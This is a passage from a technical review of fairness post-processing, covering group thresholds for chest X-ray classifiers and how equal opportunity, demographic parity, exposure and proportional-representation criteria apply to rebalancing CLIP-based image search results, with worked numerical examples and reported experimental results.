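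Other researchers have tried separate thresholds on medical images. *FairREAD* (2024) chooses a threshold for each demographic subgroup that brings the true positive rate as close as possible to the true negative rate within that subgroup. This does not guarantee equal error rates between subgroups, because both rates could be 85% in one subgroup and 75% in another. Lotfinia and colleagues also describe a study by Lotter in which choosing thresholds by the angle of the X-ray reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses. A hospital could do this without using a patient's race, because the angle is part of the imaging record.

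*FairREAD* sets its thresholds on the training images, which is risky with image models. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that large image classifiers often make almost no errors on their training data, so gaps in error rates between groups appear only on new images. Choosing thresholds on separate validation images avoids this problem, although the validation set must include enough people from each group.

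Zietlow and colleagues tested a range of fairness methods on the CelebA face photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. The existing methods narrowed the gap in error rates but lowered accuracy for both men and women, with a larger drop for the better-off group. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, where only that group loses accuracy. All of these methods changed the training or its data, so the experiment is not direct evidence about thresholds.

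Only Zietlow and colleagues' own method, which adds synthetic faces to the training data, raised accuracy for the worse-off group. With 10,000 training photographs, that group's accuracy rose from 85.68% to 85.93% and overall accuracy also rose, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Judging by the gap alone would therefore have meant rejecting a method that made the model more accurate for both groups, so they recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. Cruz and Hardt's main comparison uses overall accuracy and the gap between groups, so it does not show whether the worst-off group gained.

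Group thresholds cannot improve a model's ability to recognise anything. If a shared threshold is already the most accurate one for each group, moving any group's threshold can only make decisions about that group less accurate. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* notes that levelling down may not occur when a model is unable to treat groups differently, but group thresholds always allow different treatment. Equalised odds post-processing lowered overall accuracy in Chen and colleagues' CelebA experiments. Group thresholds are more promising for the chest X-ray classifiers, where they could make decisions about a group more accurate by correcting for scores that are too high or too low.

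Thresholds that work at one hospital may not work at another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research by Yang and others, which found that medical image models corrected to be fair on their original kind of data were not consistently fair on new datasets. A hospital may therefore need to set thresholds using its own patients. For 13 chest X-ray findings and four racial groups, it would need 52 thresholds, and setting each one requires enough patients with and without the finding.

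## How the methods translate to ranked search results

A hospital asks the same 13 questions about every chest X-ray, so it can set its thresholds in advance. In image search, the question changes with every query, and the system returns a fixed number of images regardless of how many match. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply equalised odds post-processing or reject-option classification directly to text-to-image search. But researchers have developed ranking versions of the same fairness criteria, and these show which parts of the methods carry over to images.

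### Images in place of applicants

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, treat a search as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each pair of query and item. For image search, this gives the following translation:

| Lending | Image search |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Image in the candidate pool |
| Outcome: would repay | Relevance: the image fits the query |
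| Score | Similarity between image and query |
| Threshold | Cut below rank K |
| Gets a loan | Appears in the top K |
| Applicant's group | Group of the person in the image |

The definitions then need no other change. Equal opportunity, for example, becomes

Pr{returned | relevant, shows a woman} = Pr{returned | relevant, shows a man}

Konstantinov and Lampert use these definitions to train fairer ranking models, not to adjust finished ones. Their probabilities are averages over queries, so a system can meet the criterion overall but fail it on individual queries. Suppose "engineer" and "nurse" each have ten relevant images of men and ten of women. A system that returns the ten men for "engineer" and the ten women for "nurse" has a true positive rate of 50% for both groups, yet each page shows only one gender. Preventing this requires applying the criterion to each query separately.

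The groups could also be defined by who is searching. A company might compare Recall@K for men and women who use its service, to see whether both find what they are looking for. This is a different problem, and changing the mix of people in the pictures may not help.

### Why thresholds become quotas

A bank can lower one group's threshold without changing the other's, but a page of search results holds only K images. Each extra image of a woman therefore replaces an image of a man. Separate thresholds for the two groups must together let through exactly K images, so choosing them amounts to setting a quota for each group and filling it with that group's highest-scoring images.

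For example, a pool might contain 1,000 images, 700 of men and 300 of women. For the query "engineer", 100 of them are relevant: 80 of men and 20 of women. The system returns 20 images, all of them relevant. Ranking by similarity alone happens to give 18 images of men and 2 of women.

| Rule | Men | Women | Share of all men's and women's images returned | Share of relevant men's and women's images returned |
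|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 18 | 2 | 2.6% and 0.7% | 22.5% and 10% |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 6 | 2% and 2% | 17.5% and 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 16 | 4 | 2.3% and 1.3% | 20% and 20% |
| Equal representation | 10 | 10 | 1.4% and 3.3% | 12.5% and 50% |

Demographic parity requires the results to have the same gender mix as the whole pool, while equal opportunity requires them to have the same mix as the relevant images. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the same correspondence, and LinkedIn's re-ranker for recruiters targets the mix of qualified candidates.

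*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2024) treats equal representation as a special case of proportional representation. All three rules are then proportional, but to different reference populations: the pool, the relevant images, or an imagined population that is half women.

Researchers who evaluate image search often use the pool as the reference without discussing the alternatives. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), for instance, measures skew by dividing each group's share of the top 100 results by its share of the dataset, taking the logarithm and keeping the largest absolute value. For the 20 results above, the skew is 1.10 for similarity alone, 0.51 for equal representation, 0.41 for equal opportunity and 0 for demographic parity, so a system that satisfies equal opportunity perfectly would still count as biased under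 this measure.

Equal opportunity also reproduces any imbalance among the relevant images. If women hold 30% of engineering jobs but appear in only 20% of the pool's pictures of engineers, they get 20% of the results, or 4 on a page of 20. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, point out that people may treat the results for "CEO" as a sample of real CEOs. The page of engineers treats the available pictures fairly, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sample of real engineers.

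The rules also differ in how soon they run out of relevant images. At K = 50, equal representation needs 25 images of women, but only 20 are relevant. The system must either add five irrelevant ones or fall short of equal representation. Demographic parity needs 15 and equal opportunity needs 10, so both can still be met with relevant images. Demographic parity fails by K = 70, when it needs 21. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their method for equal representation has this limit, but they expect it to matter little for web search, where pools are very large. But even a very large pool may contain few good matches for a very specific query.

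Under equal opportunity, both groups' relevant images run out together at K = 100. At that point, if each group's relevant images rank above its irrelevant ones, only a split of 80 and 20 satisfies the criterion. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) reports a similar result for a family of rules for selecting people. When the number of places equals the number of qualified people, those rules achieve equalised odds only if they select exactly the qualified people.

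Quotas must be whole numbers, so a system may need some randomness again. With K = 12, equal opportunity requires 2.4 images of women. A system can achieve this on average by randomly showing two on 60% of pages and three on the other 40%.

The optimality proof of Hardt and colleagues can accommodate a limit on the number of results, because such a limit is also an oblivious criterion. The limit then holds on average, not on every page. The proof also requires the best possible relevance score for the query, and CLIP similarity does not meet that requirement.

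### Why equalised odds adds little in a large pool

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. In a search, a group's false positive rate is the share of its irrelevant images that the system returns. Since the system returns only K images,

false positive rate ≤ K / (number of irrelevant images in the group)

The pool above has 620 irrelevant images of men and 280 of women. At K = 20, the false positive rate can't exceed 3.2% for men or 7.1% for women, even if every result is irrelevant. In a pool of a million images with 300,000 of women, almost all irrelevant, the limit for women is about 0.007%. The gap between the two groups' rates can't exceed this limit either, so equalised odds nearly reduces to equal opportunity.

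Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that even under an ideal ranking, the average irrelevant item gets almost no attention because there are so many irrelevant items. Geyik and colleagues consider the case where all results are relevant, which makes both false positive rates exactly zero.

Such tiny rates can hide a problem that any user would notice. Suppose the large pool again has 80 relevant images of men and 20 of women. The system returns eight relevant images of men, two relevant images of women and ten irrelevant images of women. The true positive rate is 10% for both groups, and the false positive rates differ by only about 0.003 percentage points, yet all the irrelevant results are images of women. Checking for predictive parity reveals the problem, since 100% of the returned images of men are relevant but only 17%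 of the returned images of women are.

### Missing labels and shifting scores

Calculating the 16–4 split required a relevance label for every image. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a search company has no such record for most queries, and Konstantinov and Lampert describe judging every item for a query as impractical. Each new query also needs its own labels, because labels for "engineer" are little help with "person repairing a bicycle".

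Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, use probabilities instead of labels. They imagine a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Its model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest a 1% chance. The model has less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives them all a 10% chance. If these probabilities are accurate, about 200 minority applicants are qualified, but a college that reviews applicants from highest to lowest probability fills its places before it reaches any minority applicants.

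Their criterion, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, applies at every cut k. With pᵢ as the probability that candidate i is relevant, the ratio

(sum of pᵢ over the group's members in the top k) / (sum of pᵢ over the whole group)

must be the same for both groups. To build the ranking, the algorithm repeatedly takes the best remaining candidate from each group and adds whichever one leaves the two ratios closer together. Rastogi and Joachims prove that this loses few relevant candidates compared with the best possible ranking that is equally fair.

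In a small example with four expected relevant candidates in each group, sorting by probability produced a gap of 83 percentage points between the groups' ratios in the top four. The gap was 50 points under demographic parity and 15 under the proposed method. The average number of relevant candidates in the top four fell only from 3.3 to 3.0.

But the probabilities must be calibrated within each group, and a cosine similarity is not a probability. An operator would need labelled images to convert similarities into probabilities, and the right conversion could differ between queries as well as groups. Rastogi and Joachims also assume that a person reviews the candidates and accurately rejects the unsuitable ones, whereas in an image search, users see the unsuitable images themselves.

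Similarity scores are also hard to compare across queries. A similarity of 0.30 may be among the highest for one query and ordinary for another, so an operator cannot reuse the same threshold for both. Small differences between groups can also have large effects on the ranking. *FairCLIP* (2022) reports that, in the CelebA face photographs, the average similarity to "A photo of a smart person" was 0.41 for men and 0.40 for women, yet almost all of the top 100 images showed men.

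Such a small gap can matter this much because only the highest scores reach the first page. If the scores in both groups followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, 2.3% of the men and 0.13% of the women would score above a cut-off of 0.43. Adding 0.01 to every woman's score would close the gap for this query, but it would widen the gap for a query where women already score higher.

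Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, come closest to translating Hardt and colleagues' methods directly. They argue that the original methods do not apply to rankings, where fairness has to hold for the ranks themselves. Their version of equal opportunity requires relevant items from every group to have the same score distribution, so that true positive rates match across groups at any score threshold.

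A post-processing method can replace each score with its percentile among relevant items from the same group. Suppose an image of a woman scores 0.31, which is higher than 80% of the relevant images of women. Its new score is 0.80. An image of a man might need an original score of 0.33 to get the same new score. Operators can blend the old and new scores if the full correction reduces accuracy too much.

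For equalised odds, Nandy and colleagues divide the range of scores into intervals and move items between them at random, with probabilities that depend on each item's group. A linear program can find the probabilities that change the scores least. The method extends the random flipping of yes-or-no predictions to scores.

These methods still require data on which items were relevant. A recommender system can use clicks, but people click more on items near the top, whatever their quality. Nandy and colleagues correct for this by assuming that responses decline with position in the same way for every query and item. Their guarantee also applies to scores pooled across all queries, so a gap against women for "engineer" can cancel one against men for "nurse".

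### Position and randomised rankings

A quota constrains which items appear on the page but not where they appear. Researchers model the effect of position by giving each rank a weight that represents the attention an item there receives. A common choice for rank j is 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1 for the top result, 0.63 for the next and 0.23 for the twentieth. An item's exposure is the weight of its position, averaged over rankings if the system varies them.

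On the equal-opportunity page with 16 men and 4 women, the women get 13% of the exposure if they hold the last four places and 36% if they hold the first four. Both orderings satisfy equal opportunity as a rule about inclusion, but neither gives women the 20% that would match their share of the relevant images.

Singh and Joachims show how a ranking can magnify a tiny difference in relevance. Three men apply for a job with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. The average relevance differs by only 0.03, but the women get 45% less exposure under the weights above. (Singh and Joachims give the figure as 30%, which does not match their formula.)

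Their solution is to randomise the ranking. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i appears at position j, uᵢ its relevance and vⱼ the weight of the position. The program is

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 for each item and for each position, plus a fairness constraint. If the fairness constraint is linear, this is a linear program, like the one for equalised odds. A standard result, the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, then turns the table of probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability. The system draws one of them for each search. Randomised rankings thus do the work that randomised thresholds do in lending.

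If one man and one woman have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.77, sorting by relevance always puts the man first. To give them equal exposure, the ranking must put him first with a probability of 50%. To give them exposure in proportion to their relevance, that probability must be 54%.

Singh and Joachims propose three fairness constraints. Their version of demographic parity gives each group the same average exposure. The "disparate treatment" constraint makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. The "disparate impact" constraint makes each group's average expected clicks proportional to its average relevance, where expected clicks are modeled as exposure multiplied by relevance.

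The click constraint is the closest match to equal opportunity. It requires the ratio

Σ (relevance × exposure) / Σ relevance

to be the same in each group. If every image is either relevant or irrelevant, this is the average exposure of the group's relevant images. Giving the top K positions a weight of 1 and all others 0 turns it into the true positive rate. If relevance is a probability instead, it becomes Rastogi and Joachims's ratio at k = K.

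The disparate treatment constraint is weaker in one respect. It also counts the exposure of irrelevant images, so a system could meet it by showing a group's worst matches. In Rastogi and Joachims's small example, a policy that equalised the groups' exposure over the whole ranking left a gap of 58 points in the top four, larger than the gap under demographic parity.

Diaz and colleagues set a stricter standard that requires all items of the same relevance to have the same expected exposure. A system that meets it gives relevant images of men and women equal exposure, and does the same for irrelevant ones, without needing to know anyone's gender. No fixed ranking can meet the standard, since one relevant image always comes before another. Choosing 20 of the 100 relevant engineers at random and showing them in random order would meet it. The page would show four women on average, but about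 one page in 20 would show at most one woman. Drawing four women and 16 men separately avoids this but requires gender labels.

Randomness is easier to defend in search than in lending, because a refused applicant may have no other chance of a loan, whereas an image has a new chance of ranking well with each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that anyone who repeats a query sees the same page. Exposure still evens out across many users, but each user may keep seeing an unbalanced page. This matters if the concern is stereotyping, because people form beliefs from the pages they see rather than from the average over all pages.

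In a version of the job example, requiring equal average exposure lowered the usefulness of the ranking by only 0.4%. But the constraint ignores relevance, so if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the program would produce the same mixture of rankings, with an unsuitable candidate in roughly every other place.

The program also grows quickly, since 1,000 images in 1,000 positions need a million probabilities. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) groups all the positions that users never see into one dummy position. For a page of 20 results, this leaves 21,000 probabilities.

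### Swapping near-tied images around the cut

Reject-option classification has no established counterpart for a cut at rank K, but one is simple to construct. The boundary lies halfway between the scores at ranks K and K + 1, with a chosen margin on either side. Images outside the margin stay in or out of the top K as before. Within the margin, images of the under-represented group fill the remaining places first, in order of score, and other images take any that are left.

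Suppose the similarity ranking for "engineer" looks like this around rank 20:

| Rank | Shows | Similarity | Before | After, with a margin of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Man | 0.312 | In | In |
| 18 | Man | 0.306 | In | Out |
| 19 | Woman | 0.305 | In | In |
| 20 | Man | 0.303 | In | Out |
| 21 | Woman | 0.301 | Out | In |
| 22 | Man | 0.299 | Out | Out |
| 23 | Woman | 0.298 | Out | In |
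| 24 | Woman | 0.291 | Out | Out |

The boundary is 0.302, so the margin covers ranks 18 to 23. These ranks include three places on the page and three women, so the women take all three places. The page changes from 18 men and 2 women to 16 men and 4 women, which happens to satisfy equal opportunity. As in lending, the rule amounts to two thresholds, 0.297 for women and 0.307 for men. When the number of women in the margin differs from the number of places, the fixed K shifts one of these thresholds.

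The original rule changes decisions for loan applicants with scores near 0.5 because the model's predictions there are uncertain. That reason may not apply to images near rank K, whose relevance can be quite clear. If there are 100 relevant images of engineers and only 20 places, the images on both sides of the cutoff are probably all relevant, and swapping them makes almost no difference to the user. At K = 150, they are probably all irrelevant. The argument for swapping images near the cutoff is therefore that they are about equally good.

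A fixed margin of 0.005 would also suit some queries better than others, because the scale of the scores varies between queries. Defining the margin by rank, such as ranks 15 to 25, avoids this but may include images that are not close in score. Neither version guarantees a particular balance, since the outcome depends on who appears in the images near the cutoff. Neither changes the top results, which get most of the attention.

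The nearest published method, from *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026), swaps neighbours throughout the ranking. It is designed for continuous attributes such as age. It counts the pairs of people in which the older one ranks higher and the pairs in which the younger one does, and treats a ranking as fair when the two counts are nearly equal. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair, so the difference between the counts changes by two. If all swaps count equally, the method provably reaches the fairness target with as few swaps as possible. Another version weights each swap by the difference between the two people's scores, so swapping people with nearly equal scores counts for very little.

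For two groups, the criterion becomes pairwise parity, meaning a randomly chosen woman is as likely to rank above a randomly chosen man as below him. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses this criterion to find the closest fair ranking when some items are tied.

Pairwise parity weights a swap at rank 900 the same as one at rank 20. Fair Bubble Sort could therefore meet its target in a pool of 1,000 images without changing the first page.

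## Experiments that rebalance image search results

Most researchers who experiment on image search focus mainly on the first page of results. They usually count the people from each group who appear there and try to bring the numbers closer to a target. None of the experiments below is designed to equalise error rates, although one measures something close to them.

### Why gender-blind scores still give skewed pages

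Kong and colleagues show why removing gender information from the embeddings is not enough to give men and women equal representation in search results. The system scores each image by comparing its embedding with the same query, so if the embeddings are unrelated to the gender of the person shown, the scores are too. The top-scoring images should then have roughly the same gender mix as the whole pool. If 70% of the people in the pool are men, a page of 20 will show about 14 men and 6 women. This satisfies demographic parity, but equal representation requires ten of each.

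The researchers checked this on about 3,000 images that Google returned for 45 occupations. They sorted the images by similarity to the query "engineer" and divided them into 100 slices of about 30. With ordinary CLIP embeddings, slices with higher similarity contained more men. They then applied CLIP-clip, Wang and colleagues' method of deleting the parts of an embedding that reveal most about gender. The trend almost disappeared, but men still outnumbered women at every level of similarity.

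Across all 45 occupations, the gender gap in the top 100 now clustered around 0.4, or about 70 people of one gender and 30 of the other. Kong and colleagues say this is the gap in the pool itself. That figure is doubtful, because they also found an average gap of 0.637 in 100 images picked at random, which should resemble the pool. However, the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

Skew can therefore come from the model, which may score one group higher, or from the candidate pool, which may contain more of one group. An operator could balance the pool before anyone searches it, but this would delete useful images. In the earlier example of a pool with 700 images of men and 300 of women, the operator would have to delete 400 images of men without knowing what people will search for. On average, this would remove 46 of the 80 relevant images of male engineers.

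### Post-hoc Bias Mitigation

Kong and colleagues balance the results after scoring instead. Their method, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, works as follows:

1. Predict whether each image shows a man, a woman or neither. "Not applicable" covers cartoon characters, for instance, and people whose clothing hides their face and body.
2. Rank the images within each of these three sets by similarity to the query.
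3. Compare the average similarity of the best remaining man and woman with the similarity of the best remaining "not applicable" image.
4. If the pair's average is higher, add both images to the page. Otherwise add the "not applicable" image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the page is full.

Suppose a page has five places and the pool contains these images:

| Image | Predicted group | Similarity |
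|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 0.32 |
| B | Man | 0.31 |
| C | Man | 0.30 |
| D | Woman | 0.29 |
| E | Woman | 0.27 |
| F | Not applicable | 0.30 |
| G | Not applicable | 0.26 |

The first pair, A and D, averages 0.305, which is higher than F's 0.30, so both go on the page. The next pair, B and E, averages 0.29, so F goes on before them. B and E then rank above G and fill the last two places. Ranking by similarity alone would have returned A, B, C, D and F, so the only change is that E replaces C.

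When every image shows a man or a woman, the method is a quota that gives each group half the places. If the number of places is odd, the last one goes to a randomly chosen group. Like Hardt and colleagues' derived predictors, the method uses only each image's score and group. But it aims for equal representation rather than equalised odds, and it does not depend on which images are relevant.

The group predictions come from a trained classifier or from CLIP itself. One CLIP-based method compares each image with the words "man" and "woman". Another adds "male" or "female" to the query and checks which of the two phrases fits the image better.

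### What a balanced page costs

The main test, Occupation 1, uses Google's top 100 images for each of the 45 occupations. An image counts as relevant to an occupation if Google returned it for that term. The gap is the difference between the numbers of men and women in the top 100, divided by 100 and averaged over the occupations.

| Method | Gap in the top 100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.623 | 58.3% |
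| CLIP with a debiasing prompt | 0.637 | 59.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.377 | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.232 | 44.0% |
| Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, with gender from prompts | 0.056 | 46.1% |

On a page showing 100 people, a gap of 0.623 means 81 of one gender and 19 of the other, and a gap of 0.056 means 53 and 47. CLIP-clip lost nearly as much recall as Post-hoc Bias Mitigation but left a much larger gap.

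Some of the lost recall is unavoidable in this test, because showing men and women equally soon uses up the relevant images of whichever gender has fewer. If 90 of an occupation's 100 relevant images show men, a page with 50 people of each gender can hold at most 60 relevant images. Even with annotators' gender labels, which removed the gap entirely, recall was only 49.1%.

In the earlier engineer example, equal representation made the true positive rates less equal. Kong and colleagues do not report true positive rates separately for men and women, so their results don't show whether the same happened in their experiments.

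A second dataset covers 96 occupations and has labels for skin tone as well as gender. The gender gap fell from 0.357 to 0.044 with prompts, and recall fell from 46.2% to 42.5%. Balancing skin tone with a trained classifier reduced the skin-tone gap from 0.500 to 0.096, but recall fell further, from 46.2% to 37.9%.

On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, each query has one correct image, and the cost depended heavily on the number of results:

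| Results returned | Recall, CLIP | Recall, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 92.6% |

The likely reason is that the method chooses a gender at random when it has an odd number of places to fill. With only one place, it shows the best image from the chosen group, so it leaves out a correct image of a man about half the time. With ten places, it shows the five best images of each gender, and the correct one is usually among them. The difference would be noticeable at the top of the page to someone looking for a particular photograph, but would matter very little to a person browsing ten results.

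The gender gap in the top ten results on Flickr30K fell from 0.359 to 0.164. These figures are not comparable with the occupation figures, because they are averaged in a way that lets a surplus of men for one query cancel a surplus of women for another. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, by Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), criticises Wang and colleagues' work for averaging this way.

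An operator who wants to lose less recall can balance only some of the places in the results. At each step, the system then chooses at random whether to add a balanced pair or the most similar remaining image. When Kong and colleagues varied the probability of adding a pair, CLIP-clip and adversarial training also kept recall high if a fairly large gap was acceptable, but they did worse when the aim was a small gap.

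### One search for each group

Ali and colleagues tested a simpler approach that needs no labels for the images in the pool. To find ten images for "a photo of a doctor", the system searches for "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", then returns the top five from each search. For race, it runs one search per racial group.

They compared this with CLIP-clip, a debiasing prompt, and fair PCA, which transforms the embeddings to remove information about the protected attribute. They measured skew with the same logarithmic formula as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, but compared each group's share of the results with an equal share instead of its share of the dataset. A skew of zero means perfect balance. For gender, a skew of 1.64 means about 90 people of one gender and 10 of the other in 100 results, and a skew of 0.04 means about 52 and 48.

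| Test | CLIP | One search per group | Fair PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender, top 10 | 2.47 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| FairFace, gender, top 100 | 1.64 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| MS-COCO, gender, top 10 | 2.61 | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| FairFace, race, top 10 | 2.66 | 1.56 | 2.66 |
| FairFace, race, top 100 | 2.20 | 1.15 | 1.06 |

FairFace is a collection of about 100,000 face photographs labeled for gender, race and age. Searching once per group, the simplest method, gave the lowest gender skew on all three datasets where Ali and colleagues measured skew.

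The method worked less well for race. FairFace has seven racial categories, so ten results cannot represent them equally. The value 2.66 appears to be the score for a page that leaves out at least one group. The method also depends on which faces CLIP associates with the added words. When those words name a racial group, annotators may have put some of the people returned in a different category. In the top 100 results, fair PCA did slightly better.

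Fair PCA's results also support the argument about gender-blind embeddings. With Fair PCA, the groups' images had statistically indistinguishable average similarity to most queries, but the top results were still sometimes skewed. Ali and colleagues explain that a search returns only a small subset of the images, and that subset can be unbalanced even when the groups' averages match.

Balancing the results did not always make them less relevant. Ali and colleagues also searched for nine professions in a dataset with about 900 test images of each. Among the correct images in the top 30, the gap between men and women fell from 0.63 to 0.24, while 97% of the results remained correct. The results for Occupation 1 were much worse because each page had as many places as there were relevant images. In the nine-profession searches, about 900 relevant images were available for 30 places, so the system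 was much less likely to run out of relevant images of either gender.

Ali and colleagues argue that the right goal depends on the purpose of the search. If the results lead to decisions about the people shown, they recommend that the outcome not depend on group. This means equal opportunity where people would agree on the correct label, and demographic parity for subjective queries such as "genius". If the purpose is to show a range of people, as in a recruitment brochure for scientists, they recommend equal numbers from each group. The two aims can conflict, and they argue that many papers choose between them without saying so.

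Searching once per group aims to return equal numbers from each group. It also did well on demographic parity, but mainly because most of the datasets already had roughly balanced groups; FairFace, for example, is 53% male. The researchers couldn't measure equal opportunity in the test on professions because that requires gender labels for all the relevant images, and they had labelled only those the searches returned.

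### Representing several groups at once

Like a bank's decisions, a page of results can be balanced on each attribute but not on their combinations. Oesterling and colleagues designed their metric, Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR), to detect this. It compares the k images on a page with a reference population:

MPR = max over c in C of |average of c(x) over the k results − average of c(x) over the reference population|

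Each function c describes something about a person, and C is the set of functions the operator chooses to check. In the simplest case, c(x) is 1 if the person belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, so MPR is the largest gap between any group's share of the page and its share of the reference population.

Suppose a page shows ten white men and ten Black women, and each of the four combinations of race and gender makes up a quarter of the reference population. If C contains only "woman" and "Black", MPR is 0, because each group makes up half of both the page and the population. If C also contains "white woman", MPR is 0.25, because white women make up a quarter of the population and none of the page. MPR therefore depends on which functions the operator includes in C.

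Listing a target for every combination soon becomes impractical, so Oesterling and colleagues use a sample of images to stand for the reference population. They prove that the sample needs at most

m = 32 · VC(C)/ε² + log(2M/δ)/ε²

images to estimate MPR to within ε for M queries, with probability at least 1 − δ. VC(C) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of yes-or-no functions is. The formula assumes that these functions take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. With a dimension of 10, an error of 0.1, 1,000 queries and 95% confidence, about 33,000 images are enough. Raising the number of queries to a million adds only about 700 images, but doubling the dimension nearly doubles the total. Oesterling and colleagues describe the bound as conservative.

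Choosing whom the sample should represent requires judgment that a formula can't replace. Oesterling and colleagues recommend involving the people affected, because any bias in the sample carries over to the results. They also let the sample depend on the query. For "programmer", for instance, the system can take the 10,000 FairFace images that best match the word and use their demographic mix as the target. But if CLIP associates programmers with men, that selection may contain too many men, and the target would then reproduce part of the bias it was meant to correct.

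To find a page that is both relevant and representative, they use an algorithm called MOPR. Checking every function in C directly could take forever, so it adds constraints only as they become necessary:

1. Choose the k images with the highest total similarity to the query, ignoring representation.
2. Find the function in C on which this selection differs most from the reference population.
3. If the difference is within the allowed tolerance ρ, stop.
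4. Otherwise, add a constraint that limits the difference on that function to ρ, choose again under all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.

This is a cutting-plane method, since each new constraint cuts away some of the unacceptable selections. Step 2 can use ordinary regression, with a target value of 1/k for each selected image, 0 for each unselected image, and −1/m for each of the m reference images. The best-fitting function is the one that most clearly separates the page from the reference population.

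To run faster, the algorithm first selects fractions of images, such as 0.4 of an image, which makes the selection a linear program. It then rounds the fractions to whole images. Oesterling and colleagues found that few fractions appear when the tolerance is moderate, so rounding changes little. When the tolerance is very small, the rounded page can differ noticeably from the best one.

They tested the algorithm on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, age and race. The reference population had equal numbers in every category. The table shows the average make-up of 50 results over ten queries about occupations. It also includes maximal marginal relevance (MMR), an older method that picks images one at a time and favours those unlike the images already chosen. With perfect balance, every combination would make up 10% of the results.

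| Group | Similarity alone | MMR | MOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 21.2% | 28.8% | 7.8% |
| White women | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| Black men | 13.2% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Black women | 6.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Asian men | 10.8% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Asian women | 4.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Indian men | 21.2% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Indian women | 2.8% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Other men | 1.4% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Other women | 1.6% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
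| All women | 32.2% | 35.4% | 50.0% |

MOPR gave women exactly half the places and each racial category exactly a fifth, for every query. The shares for combinations of gender and race were much closer to equal than before, but they still ranged from 7.0% for Asian women to 13.0% for Asian men, an average of 3.5 and 6.5 images on a page of 50. MMR barely changed women's share, which suggests that choosing images that look different from one another is a poor substitute for choosing them by group.

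The remaining imbalance probably comes from the choice of C. In their main experiments, Oesterling and colleagues used linear functions of the labels. A linear function adds one number for a person's gender to another for their race, so it cannot single out a combination such as Asian women. With these functions, MPR is zero whenever the totals for gender and race match the reference population, even if the combinations do not. The researchers also tested decision trees, which can single out combinations.

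No choice of functions can fit every combination of demographic groups on a short page. FairFace's two genders, seven racial categories and nine age bands give 126 combinations, so a page of 50 images must leave out at least 76 of them. The operator has to accept some deviation or decide which groups matter most.

The goal here is proportional representation, which differs from equalised odds because the algorithm never compares how well the system finds relevant images of each group. Proportional representation would produce equal opportunity only if the reference population had the same mix of groups as the relevant images.

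### Exact quotas in a vector database

MPR allows small deviations, but an operator may want exact numbers. In *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases*, On, Schieber and Basu Roy (2026) study searches that must return a fixed number of images for each value of each attribute. In their example, a parent searches for a school bus driver, and the eight results must include three men, three women and two non-binary people, as well as meet quotas for race and age. Of all the sets of results that meet the quotas, the system should return the one closest to the query.

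With one attribute, the system can simply take the best images from each group until the quotas are full. With two, starting with the best image can lower the page's total similarity. Suppose a page of two must show one man and one woman, one of them Black and the other white. The similarities are 0.32 for a white man, 0.31 for a white woman, 0.29 for a Black man and 0.15 for a Black woman. If the system starts with the white man, it must add the Black woman, for a total of 0.47. The white woman and the Black man would give 0.60.

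On and colleagues solve the two-attribute problem by treating it as a network. Each gender and each race is a point, and each image is a line that joins its gender to its race. The system chooses lines so that every point has the required number and the chosen images have the lowest total distance from the query. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

A third attribute makes the problem much harder. Suppose a pool has only four images, showing a young white man, an old white woman, an old Black man and a young Black woman. A page of two must show both genders, both races and both ages. For any two of these requirements, some pair of images meets both, but no pair meets all three. On and colleagues prove that with three or more attributes, deciding whether a valid page exists is strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time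 unless P = NP. They use integer linear programming, which gives exact answers but may be slow on difficult cases.
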